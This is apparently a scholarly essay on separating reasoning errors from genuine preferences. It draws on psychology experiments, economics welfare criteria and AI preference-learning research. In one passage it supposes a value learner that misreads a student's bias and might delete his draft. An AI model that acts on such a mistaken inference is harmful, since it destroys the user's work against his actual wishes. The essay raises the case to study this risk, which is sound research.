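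*Optimal data selection* says the model explains people's choices as rational by providing a different standard. Karl Christoph Klauer proposed another standard, which judges the choice of cards by the loss from a wrong decision about the rule, and argued that it was better justified than measuring information in bits. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Information gain and decision-theoretic approaches to data selection*, answer that the two standards are equally well justified. If so, an evaluator has no way to choose between them when they give different results for a card.

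Elqayam and Evans describe two attempts to find out from the subjects which goal is theirs. They read Oaksford and Chater as saying that most people's choices show which standard is appropriate. Keith Stanovich and Richard West, in work they have since moved on from, relied on the most able subjects, who tend to choose the A and the 7, and so decided in favour of logic. Both approaches infer the standard from the behaviour it is supposed to grade, so neither fixes the goal first.

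A different story can make the goal clearer. In one version from *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023), the subject works in a bar and will lose their job unless they enforce the rule that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18. The cards show a beer, a soda, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old. In this version, 57% of answers were correct (the beer and the 16-year-old), compared with 14% for a version about numbers and colours. Someone worried about their job has no use for general information about what 25-year-olds drink. But the bar is also a more familiar setting, and some psychologists think people have a special ability to detect cheats, so the improvement may come partly from better reasoning.

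### What question were people answering?

A subject can accept the experimenter's goal of giving the right answer and still be answering a different question. Critics have argued this about both the Linda problem and the neglect of prevalence, and Samuels and colleagues review their arguments.

Jonathan Adler points out that listeners expect what they are told to be relevant. If the Linda question is only about the conjunction rule, the sketch of her is irrelevant, because the answer would be the same for anyone. A cooperative subject will therefore look for a reading on which the sketch matters. They may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which makes the popular answer correct. Gerd Gigerenzer adds that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that "and" doesn't always mean what it means in logic.

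Samuels and colleagues reply that Tversky and Kahneman still found the error after rewording the statement to rule out Adler's reading. But the rewording removed about a third of the errors, so the misreading may account for those. Adler's argument also doesn't easily explain why people do much better when asked about numbers of people, since the sketch is just as irrelevant there.

Jonathan Koehler's objection concerns an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. They told half of their subjects that a set of sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other half the reverse. One sketch described a man called Dick as married, able and well liked, which is no help in guessing his job. In both groups, the median estimate of the chance that he was an engineer was 50%. Koehler points out that Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a starting probability, but doesn't require people to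 start with the experimenter's figure. Samuels and colleagues accept this. But when the same subjects had no sketch, they did use the experimenter's figures, answering 30% in one group and 70% in the other. To defend the subjects' answers about Dick, Koehler would have to explain why an uninformative sketch changed their starting probability.

Samuels and colleagues say that Gigerenzer's argument also casts doubt on his own evidence that people reason well about numbers of people. If we can't tell how subjects understood a question, we can't trust their right answers either. Someone who misreads a question may reason well and give a wrong answer, or reason badly and happen to give the right one. Samuels and colleagues also think it inconsistent to say both that nothing was wrong with people's original answers and that new wording improves their performance. This charge is weaker, because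 clearer wording could raise scores without changing how anyone reasons. They have a better case when they ask critics to name a particular misreading and test for it, as one can with Adler's.

### Does money fix the goal?

Economists usually pay subjects for correct answers to motivate those who would otherwise not make the effort. But the payments are often small. Enke and colleagues offered 1,236 students in Nairobi either a standard bonus of $1.30 or a very high one of $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income. Each student first worked on one type of problem with no bonus, then on another type with one of the two bonuses, assigned at random.

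One problem concerned a screening test for breast cancer. One woman in a hundred has the disease, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is about 7.8%, and students earned the bonus if they came within two percentage points of the right answer. Another was a trick question. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (It costs 5 shillings, but the answer that comes to mind is 10.)

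| Task | Correct with the standard bonus | Change with the very high bonus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | +9.9 |
| Prevalence, in percentages | 11% | −2.7 |
| Prevalence, in numbers of people | 25% | +7.5 |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 |
| Cards, drinkers in a bar | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. The very high bonus also did not stop irrelevant numbers from influencing students' estimates in an anchoring task. The students did try harder, taking about 40% longer to answer, but an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of solving it. The 68 researchers and students whom Enke and colleagues asked for forecasts had expected a larger improvement. On average, they predicted that the very high bonus would raise performance by about a quarter.

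This is good evidence against the idea that people get these problems wrong because they would rather save their effort for something else. Saving effort is reasonable when little depends on the answer, as it was for the doctor who ordered a harmless blood test, but much less so when a month's income is at stake.

A bonus motivates people to find the answer that the experimenter will reward, but they still have to work out what she means by the question. In the number-and-colour version of the card task, a friend claims that every even-numbered card in his deck is green on the other side, and the student must turn over only the cards that can be "helpful" in finding out whether the friend is lying. By Oaksford and Chater's measure, the green card may well be helpful. Even a student who badly wants the money will turn it over and lose the bonus if he reads the question that way.

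The prevalence problems are harder to explain away, because each has a numerical answer determined by the information given. About nine students in ten still got it wrong in the version with percentages. We have to assume that the students wanted a month's income, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense, but few people would dispute it. Enke and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with objectively correct answers, so that errors couldn't be a matter of preference, as buying a lottery ticket can be.

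### Should psychologists stop grading?

Elqayam and Evans think that psychologists who study reasoning should describe it and leave the grading to teachers and therapists. Most of their reasons concern rule-based standards. There are usually several such standards to choose from, as with the cards, and facts about how people reason can't show how they ought to. Grading also distorts research. In studies of "if" sentences, for example, researchers often add up the valid inferences people accept and the invalid ones they reject, as if accepting and rejecting were the same mental process. Linguists gave up grading long ago. A linguist who hears "I don't know nothing" works out the grammar of the speaker's dialect instead of marking the sentence wrong.

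Some of the published replies defend grading because it is useful. Raymond Nickerson says that we want to know how we should reason as well as how we do. Simon McNair and Aidan Feeney point out that research on the neglect of prevalence, which began as a comparison with Bayes' rule, has taught psychologists a good deal, for example that people make more use of rates they have experienced than of rates they have only been told. *A role for normativism* (2011) argues that only some questions call for a standard.

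Other replies argue that we can't describe reasoning without applying some standard. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011) argues that reasoning is a competence, and that calling something a competence already applies a standard. Theodora Achourioti, Andrew Fugard and Keith Stenning argue more concretely that we can't interpret people's answers until we know what they are trying to do. Someone given two premises may be looking for a conclusion that holds in every situation the premises allow, as in an argument with an opponent. Or they may be trying to work out the one situation the writer had in mind, as we do when reading a story. A conclusion can be right for one purpose and wrong for the other. Subjects sometimes change their purpose partway through an experiment.

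Elqayam and Evans accept asking whether people achieve their goals, because they regard this as a question of fact. They distinguish "Poverty should not exist", which expresses a value, from "You must take the second exit", which only tells a driver how to get where she is going. They are right that the correct exit is a matter of fact once we know the destination. Oaksford and Chater argue similarly in their reply that the best behaviour is a matter of fact given a person's goal, environment and mental limits, and that the goal itself is also a matter of fact. They would choose between theories about the goal mainly by how well each fits the data. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that fit to behaviour can't single out one goal. Oaksford and Chater get further only because they also assume that people pursue their goals well, which reverses the strategy of fixing the goals first.

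Elqayam and Evans run into the same difficulty when they discuss gambling. They say, reasonably, that it appears irrational if rationality means making money. But they also call gamblers' failure to achieve their goals striking, because gamblers persist in behaviour that loses them more than they gain. That follows only if the gamblers' goal is to make money. The man with the lottery ticket loses money on average, but he achieves his goal if the thrill is worth enough to him. Elsewhere they concede that when two systems in one mind pursue different goals, there is no single standard for whether the person succeeds, and the judgment then seems to depend on the theorist's own values. So a psychologist who stopped judging people by the rules of logic would still be judging them whenever she said they had failed to get what they wanted.

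### From the laboratory to life

A goal set in a laboratory usually lasts no longer than the session. Only what the experimenter learns about people's mistakes might carry over to ordinary life. For example, she might pay the man with the lottery ticket for an accurate estimate of what a ticket returns on average. His answer could supply the missing second constraint, but only if he wants the payment, understands the question, and has the same estimate in mind when he is in the shop.

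The last requirement is the most doubtful. In the chess endgames, where the goal was always the same, the position predicted blunders far better than the player's rating did. In the card task, changing the story but not the logic raised the share of correct answers from 14% to 57%. How often someone errs in one task is therefore a poor guide to how often they will err in another. Particular kinds of error may carry over better. Both doctors and students neglect prevalence, and McNair and Feeney say that experts show the same biases as beginners. An evaluator who sees a doctor order a risky procedure after every positive result thus has some reason to suspect a mistake, but she still needs to ask what this doctor believes about the test.

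This also limits how much designers could teach a value learner with laboratory data. Chess endgames and paid tasks could provide millions of examples with known goals, which Schwarzer and colleagues' system needs. But the people it later observes must make the same kinds of mistakes as the people in the examples. The evidence from chess and the cards suggests that the examples would have to come from situations very like the ones in which the learner will work, and in most of those nobody has fixed the goals in advance.

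## Can the circle be broken by assuming good reasoning first?

When nobody has fixed the goals in advance, an evaluator can instead assume that people reason well and infer their goals from what they do. The man with the lottery ticket would pay at most $3, so we could infer only that his overestimate of the return and his enjoyment add up to $2. If we assume that he knows the odds, his overestimate is zero and the thrill is worth the whole $2. But we would have approved of his reasoning just as readily if he had been willing to pay $30, so the assumption lets us infer his goals but prevents us from discovering that he made a mistake.

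### Charity

Philosophers use "charity" to mean interpreting people so that they come out mostly reasonable. L. J. Cohen, one of the critics in the 1991 symposium, had defended a strong form of it in 1981. He held that standards of good reasoning come from people's own considered judgments about which inferences to accept. We test general rules against these judgments and adjust both until they agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason also has to start from these judgments. Cohen concluded that the description and the standard must match, so no experiment could show that ordinary people's underlying ability to reason is faulty.

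He explained wrong answers with the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. A speaker's competence is what she knows about her language, and her performance is what she says, which may contain slips when she is tired. In the same way, someone might be competent at reasoning and still give a wrong answer in an experiment.

In his reply to Cohen, Stich grants that subjects may misunderstand a question or bring in premises of their own, and that poor motivation, attention or short-term memory can spoil the reasoning of a competent person. He accepts that any particular finding of irrationality might therefore be mistaken, and rejects only the claim that all of them must be. Cohen had written that everyone in the debate believes they could, in principle, teach anyone else the correct rules. Stich thinks that people with severe dementia, for example, plainly could not be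 taught them.

Cohen's explanations are useful as long as we test them one at a time. If students neglect prevalence because they don't care about the answer, the chance to earn a month's income should improve their answers, but in Enke and colleagues' experiment it didn't. Someone who responds to each such result with a new excuse can never be proved wrong, because he decided beforehand that people reason well.

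The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned charity into a method of prediction. We can often predict a chess computer's next move without knowing its program, by working out what a good move would be. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he thinks we do the same with people. We credit them with the beliefs they ought to have, given what they have seen, and the desires they ought to have, given their needs. Then we expect them to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. If a prediction fails, we look for something they didn't know, or something they wanted more than we thought, and question their rationality only as a last resort.

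Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that we do not in fact assume good reasoning first. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. If we had to describe everyone as ideally rational, we could not even say that a man had miscalculated his bank balance. Research on errors of reasoning would become incoherent, and Dennett himself wrote that this kind of explanation puts the prediction of lapses "in principle beyond its scope".

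One could relax the assumption by allowing each person some specified defects. Stich prefers this version, but Dennett had doubts about it. He compared it to adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal if it has no more than k illegal moves.

Stich himself proposes that we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal. He contrasts two factory workers who fail to prevent an accident. Oscar had data that implied danger, but only through a theorem that nobody proved until six months later, so we readily believe he missed the danger. Otto had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashed. He saw it flash but says evacuating never occurred to him. We can't imagine making that mistake, so we suspect a hidden motive.

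This seems right as a description of how people judge each other, and it lets an evaluator find mistakes, but only the kinds she recognises. She will take an error for good sense if she makes it herself without knowing it, and for a strange desire if she could never imagine making it. For example, a doctor who neglects prevalence would see nothing wrong with a colleague who orders the risky procedure after every positive result.

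Dennett also suggested that evolution might justify the assumption, since natural selection should favour true beliefs. Stich replied that selection can also favour false beliefs that keep an animal safe, such as the belief that every food resembling one that made it ill is poisonous. Selection may still have made people good at surviving and reproducing, but those need not be the goals Smith values.

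### Reliable or careless?

A single slip refutes the assumption that someone always reasons perfectly, so AI researchers usually assume noisy rationality instead. In the standard version, the probability that a person picks option a is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a)),

where V(a) is the option's value to that person and β measures how reliably they pick better options. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option.

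Suppose a man picks A over B three times in four. Dividing the two probabilities gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (V(A) − V(B))) = 3,

so β times the gap in value must equal ln 3, or about 1.1. His choices tell us the product and nothing about the two factors:

| β | V(A) − V(B) | Average regret per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2.7 |
| −1 | −1.1 | 0.82 |

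He may be fairly reliable and care a little, or careless and care a great deal. In the first three rows he picks the worse option a quarter of the time, so his average regret is a quarter of the gap. That regret differs a hundredfold between the first row and the third, although he makes the same choices in both. In the last row he prefers B and usually picks the worse option. Researchers exclude this case by requiring β to be at least zero, and only this small charitable assumption keeps the learner from inferring the opposite of his goals.

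The confound does no harm if β is the same in all of a person's choices. Suppose the man also picks C over B nine times in ten. Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, the gap in value between C and B must be exactly twice the gap between A and B, whatever β is. That is enough for a learner that only has to help him choose among A, B and C.

But people are more reliable in some choices than in others. In the chess endgames, the same players always wanted to win but blundered far more often in some positions. The man may therefore value C no more than A and find it easier to see that C is better than B. Comparisons between people raise the same difficulty. If a hospital can give only one of two patients the treatment they prefer, it matters whether each of them is in the second row of the table or the third. The choices alone can't separate the two cases, but response times may help.

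A person's reliability also changes as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. An observer who inferred her tastes from her early choices would misjudge them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what the observer can learn under two different assumptions about her.

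The first is that her average regret per choice shrinks toward zero. The observer can then find her favourite by always guessing whatever she chose last. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total regret is at most one unit more than the limit on her own. But the observer can't learn how much she prefers her favourite to anything else. If she has watched only thrillers from the start, she may like all films equally, or she may find everything but thrillers worthless. She has no regret in either case, so any estimate of her tastes will be badly wrong in at least one.

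The second assumption is that her estimates of how much she likes each kind of film converge on the truth, and that she chooses by noisy rationality on the basis of those estimates. Now her occasional lapses are informative, because she will pick a film she quite likes more often than one she hates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the values of all the options, up to a constant added to each, with an average error that shrinks as the choices accumulate. For two options, their method amounts to

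V(A) − V(B) = (1/β) × ln(share of A / share of B).

The observer has to supply β. If the assumed β is ten times too large, every estimated gap will be ten times too small, however many films she watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that noisy rationality doesn't capture people's mental limits, since someone who fits the formula perfectly would have to know every option's exact value.

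### The cost of thinking

A noisy chooser makes mistakes for no reason. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offered a more charitable account in 2020, which they call resource-rational analysis. They assume that people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention. In the notation of Stich's criterion, people use the strategy s with the highest value of

EV(s) − C(s),

where C(s) is the cost of thinking in that way. A psychologist who applies the method assumes certain limits, works out the best strategy under those limits, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumed limits if the two disagree.

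Suppose the woman with the 10% threshold has to work out for herself what her positive result means. If she neglects prevalence and has the procedure, she loses about 0.8 on average, on the scale where the burden of the procedure is 1. If the effort of calculating would have been a burden of more than 0.8, then skipping the calculation was her best option. Nothing prevents an evaluator from assuming that it was, and almost any mistake can be excused in the same way, by assuming that the thinking needed to avoid it would have been a greater burden than the mistake. The evaluator then has a third explanation to consider, alongside a faulty strategy and an unusual goal.

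To test the account, we have to specify how much effort the problem takes before using that effort to explain the error. One way is to keep the problem the same and raise the stakes. Enke and colleagues did much the same in Nairobi, where even the very high bonus did not improve answers to the prevalence problem stated in percentages.

A defender could reply that more thought would not have been worth it even then. In that experiment, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of solving it. If the extra time caused the improvement, a minute was worth 1.3 cents with the $1.30 bonus and $1.30 with the $130 one. For students who mostly had less than $130 a month to live on, $1.30 is a lot of money for a minute's work. If they were weighing effort against money, they should probably have spent much more than 40% longer on each problem. More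 plausibly, most of them knew no better method. That is still a kind of limit, but we can test it separately by restating the problem in numbers of people, and more students solved that version.

The cost of thinking also matters to designers of AI assistants. In Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, an assistant suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a computer program, and the user accepts or rejects each one. A user may reject a change because it makes the program worse, or because checking it would take too much effort. In their model, the probability of accepting is

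σ(κ × (gain − ρ × g(d))),

where "gain" is how much more the user values the new version, d is how far it is from the old one, g converts this distance into effort, and ρ is how strongly effort puts the user off. κ plays the role of β, and the function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. A user who accepts a change half the time may see no gain in it and find it effortless to check. Or they may see a gain of 2 and face a checking cost of 2.

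The assistant can separate these explanations by varying the size of its suggestions, because small changes take little effort to check and the user's response to them mostly reflects their value. To learn about ρ, it sometimes has to suggest changes that the user will probably reject. With one set of illustrative numbers from Zhu and colleagues, the user is equally likely to accept or reject a suggestion at a distance of 2, but the most informative suggestion is at a distance of about 3, where the user rejects it roughly five times in six.

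For this to work, the designers have to assume that effort grows with distance in a known way and that users judge each version of the program on its own. A programmer who wants her code to stay recognisably hers might reject large changes for that reason alone, and the assistant would conclude that she finds them hard to check.

### Naming the biases in advance

Explaining mistakes by noise or effort leaves out those that go consistently in one direction. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether he underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the learner knows that people usually underestimate how long things take, it can infer that he wanted to finish on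 time. But if it assumes the wrong bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasures, it might infer that he enjoys writing late into the night, and could then delete his draft so that he can write it again.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is the best-known early attempt to build biases into a learner's model of a person. It allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for $55. A month in advance, however, $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23. A person who discounts this way therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the day comes.

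In their example, people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, which leads past a donut shop, where she stops and eats donuts. She is "naive" because she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner that models both types can infer from Alice's route that she values the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them at the door.

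Evans and colleagues then gave their program a record of three lunches by one person, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by Beth's longer route. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that this person prefers the cafe, whereas a version without discounting inferred that they prefer donuts. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three lunches, 54% chose the cafe. That is close to the program's estimate but also to an even split, so it is weak evidence that the program models how people reason.

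Two other experiments are more informative. When judges had already seen Alice go to the cafe twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation for the donuts. Other judges, who knew nothing about her tastes or beliefs, more often said she preferred that donut shop or didn't know about a closer one. So people seem to diagnose temptation mainly when they already have a good idea of what someone wants.

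The program learns tastes, beliefs and the strength of the discounting together, from very few observations. It can do this because Evans and colleagues listed the possible biases in advance, which excludes the strange planners behind Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. They also chose to define a person's preferences as what she values before discounting. This favours what Alice wants when she sets out for the cafe over what she wants at the door of the donut shop, and no record of her lunches could show that this is the right choice. Agreement with human judges doesn't show it either, since they may make the same assumption. Evans and colleagues themselves called for another standard for checking such programs.

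Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a different weakness, forgetting. A simulated person has to look at an object in a side room, remember it, and walk to the matching end of a corridor. At each step, a memory of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. Apart from that, the person acts almost optimally on what they remember. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they look at the object several times before leaving. At 70% they sometimes turn back to check, and at 100% they guess without looking.

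From 100 steps, a program could estimate the chance of forgetting to within about 0.01 on average. An assistant based on it learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful where to go. These differences in treatment are appropriate, but the program had already been given the goal, the layout and a description of how memory fails. Without the goal, it would have had to allow for the possibility that someone who keeps going back to the side room likes it there.

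### When the list is wrong

Chan and colleagues compared the effects of assuming the right bias and the wrong one. They simulated agents with a range of biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling events, and had a learner infer each agent's goals. When the learner treated a biased agent as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, if a short-sighted agent heads for a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away, the learner infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

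When the learner knew the bias, however, it often learned more from a biased agent than from a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much she cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The learner had to distinguish four possible sets of goals, and it got less than 1% of the information it needed from the far-sighted driver's behaviour and half from the short-sighted driver's. Similarly, in the film example, a viewer who never made a mistake revealed only her favourite.

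In many cases, the learner did better when it was given the kind of bias, even without its strength, than when it assumed random errors. That is encouraging, because psychologists know a good deal about the kinds of mistakes people make and much less about how strongly each one affects a particular person.

Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulated agents because checking an inference about a real person would require knowing her true reward function. Experimenters would have to infer that function from what she does or says, which means assuming which biases affect her actions and reports. If they were wrong about the biases, the check would not reveal it. The results therefore show what a learner could do if it had the right list of biases, but not how anyone would know that the list is right.

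### Learning the biases

Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, then worked backwards from the person's behaviour to the goals that would have produced it. The twelve simulated people had various biases, with or without random noise, and moved through mazes that had rewards in some squares.

Since behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the goals, the network needed some further assumption. In one version, Shah and colleagues gave it the true goals for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. In another, they gave it no goals but first trained it to plan optimally, so that it started from the assumption that people reason well and then adjusted to their actual behaviour. They scored each version by how much reward an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals:

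| What the learner assumes | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People are noisily rational | 80% |
| People plan the same way in every maze, and their goals in most mazes are known | 90% |
| People plan the same way in every maze, and nearly perfectly | 86% |
| People plan the same way in every maze | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming there were none, though the advantage was smaller than it looks. The network was only an approximate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact model of a person who plans perfectly, the score for that person rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that, for now, designers should combine learning with what psychologists already know about biases.

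The last row shows that without the starting assumption that people reason well, the network inferred goals that were almost worthless but predicted people's behaviour more accurately. In new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of the person who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the version that began with the assumption. A designer who chose the version with the better predictions would therefore have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

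## How do economists tell a mistake from a preference?

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it lets people have what they would choose for themselves. This approach, called revealed preference, assumes that people choose well. Whether a tobacco tax helps people can depend on whether that assumption is true. Some 18-year-olds may start smoking because they have weighed a lifetime of addiction against the pleasure and decided it is worth it, while others may underestimate how hard it will be to stop. A tax that deters them harms the first group but may help the second, and economists can't tell the two groups apart from their cigarette purchases alone.

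### What a perfect reasoner's choices leave open

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2007) argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that choices couldn't settle what is good for people even if nobody ever made a mistake. Their extreme example is a woman who always picks cake over a painful death. She might still be happiest if death were her only option, and want cake only when she has some way of avoiding death. No choice could reveal this, because letting her choose gives her a way to avoid death. Asking whether she would like to have the choice doesn't help, since that question also gives her a way to avoid it.

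People's choices often don't show what would make them happier. Someone who always shares may enjoy sharing, or may do it only to avoid guilt and wish the occasion had never come up. *Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) adds the case of a person who would enjoy life on a farm where nobody may smoke, but would feel miserable about having decided to move there. He never moves, so his choices never show that he would be happier on the farm if he hadn't had to make the decision himself.

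Even if economists assume that a person reasons perfectly, they therefore can't determine some of that person's goals. They usually also assume that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever else was on offer. This is often sensible, but they could not confirm it by observing people's choices.

### The gambler and the coin

Kőszegi and Rabin think that with a few assumptions of this kind, choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences. Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. We offer her a ticket that pays $1 if the next flip is tails, and she will pay up to 55 cents for it. Before seeing any flips, she would have paid at most 50 cents, and after six tails she would pay only 45. (The numbers come from Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, who use a more elaborate bet.)

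Let q be the probability that she gives to tails, and let v be how much a dollar is worth to her if tails comes up, compared with a dollar if heads comes up. At a price of 55 cents, she gains 45 cents on tails and loses 55 on heads. If that is the most she will pay, the two must balance:

q × v × 0.45 = (1 − q) × 0.55, or v × q / (1 − q) ≈ 1.22.

If a dollar is worth the same to her whether the coin lands heads or tails, then v is 1 and q is 0.55. In that case she believes that tails is "due", a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy, and she loses 5 cents on average when she pays her top price. But she may know that q is 0.5 and value a dollar 22% more when tails comes up, which makes the ticket worth what she pays. As with the lottery ticket, we have one equation and two unknowns, q and v.

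The second equation comes from assuming that money has the same value in both cases. Kőszegi and Rabin call this assumption "painfully reasonable", since the alternative is a woman who values money more if the coin lands tails after a run of heads, more if it lands heads after a run of tails, and equally either way when she has seen no flips. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense.

It also has to fit the situation. If she had already bet her rent on heads, tails would leave her poorer, and an extra dollar really would be worth more to her then. Paying 55 cents for the ticket would be sensible insurance. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge the same difficulty with investors, who may bet against the stock market because they will need the money most if it falls.

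Once we accept the assumption, we can use her mistake to learn what else she wants. Suppose that after three heads she turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and chooses one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. If she had the odds right, it would be hard to explain why she wants less fruit. If she thinks tails is due, she probably prefers oranges and wants them on the side she expects to come up. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that people's behaviour can reveal their preferences even when it fails to satisfy them.

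I think they are right about the oranges, but the oranges don't help show that she is mistaken. She would choose the same way if everything good, including fruit, were worth more to her on tails, so only the assumption about value separates the two explanations.

The assumption can also justify overruling her. After three heads, she picks a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. Her bet is worth $102.50 on average, and the other is worth $105. Suppose we offer her the same pair on a new coin, but with a dollar taken off the smaller prize in each bet. With no run of heads to mislead her, she picks the better bet, which is worth $104.50. She is $2 better off on average with the new coin, even though each of its bets is worse than its counterpart on the old one. If she could choose between the coins, she might well choose the old one,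 because its bets pay more and it seems easier to predict.

The same method could help answer a more important question, which is why many small investors trade so often that fees take much of their return. They may overestimate how well the shares they buy will do, or they may enjoy trading, as the man in the shop may enjoy waiting for the draw. Kőszegi and Rabin propose offering such investors side bets on whether those shares will beat others. Eagerness to take the bets would suggest a mistaken belief. But Kőszegi and Rabin had no data from such bets, and an investor who likes backing his own picks might take them for fun too.

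In a harder case, a person has clearly made a mistake, but we can't tell which of her choices to follow. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic and would commit herself to it now if she could. During labour, she asks for the anaesthetic. Perhaps her prediction was wrong because she could not imagine the pain, in which case the later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may still have wanted a natural birth but lacked the self-control to go through with it, in which case the earlier choice is the better guide. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two explanations predict differently. That might show which explanation fits her, but we would still be assuming that a failure of self-control doesn't count as a change of mind.

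### Ranking options without explaining choices

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) tries to do without hidden goals. It treats a person's choices as a guide to her welfare because she made them, whatever her reasons. Under its criterion, option x is better for her than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses each, neither is better.

Each choice situation in their framework consists of the options and the ancillary conditions. Ancillary conditions are features of the choice that may affect what a person does but that an adviser treats as irrelevant, such as the order of a list or the time of the decision.

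The criterion works even when someone's choices are quite inconsistent. Suppose she picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, a pattern that traders could exploit with a money pump. From these choices alone, a would beat b, b would beat c, and c would beat a. But she must also choose when offered all three. If she picks a, she has chosen it with c available, so c doesn't beat a. Picking b or c breaks the cycle in the same way. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion never produces a cycle, provided that she would choose something from any finite set of options.

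The weakness of Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is that it often gives no ranking. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who could choose either a coffee mug or money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. If one person had both valuations, the criterion would rank $8 above the mug and the mug above $3, but it would not rank the mug against $5. The narrower the gap between her valuations, the closer the criterion comes to ordinary revealed preference.

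The criterion also can't class a choice as a mistake if it counts that choice as evidence. It ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, so an option she picks can't rank below anything else she could have picked at the time. If we count all of the gambler's choices and treat the earlier flips as an ancillary condition, neither of her two bets is better by this criterion, although one pays $2.50 more on average.

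To get more verdicts, Bernheim and Rangel allow an evaluator to leave out "suspect" choices, those in which the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, when traffic is coming from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a suspect choice that conflicts with choices that aren't suspect. If we leave out what the gambler does after a run of heads, the bet worth $105 comes out better, as it should. But we would leave those choices out because we think she has misjudged the coin. Someone who thought she valued money more when the coin lands tails would keep them in. An evaluator therefore still has to tell a mistake from a preference to decide which choices to count, which the criterion was meant to avoid.

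Bernheim and Rangel explain why we can't find out which of a person's choices to trust by asking her. Suppose she prefers an apple when she decides a day ahead and a chocolate bar when she decides on the spot. If we ask her a day ahead which decision should count, she is again deciding ahead of time, and we don't yet know whether to trust decisions made that way. Her answer is itself a choice, so we would need another choice to determine whether to trust it, and so on without end.

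Some economists would use evidence about attention, memory and the brain to decide which choices are suspect and exclude them. Anyone who disagrees can at least put the disputed choices back and see which conclusions change. This approach also keeps the evaluator from inventing goals that none of the person's choices support.

### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the practice of correcting people's choices to find out what they really prefer. In their view, economists who do this picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences when the person chooses. But nobody has described how the inner agent reasons, or why its preferences should be consistent.

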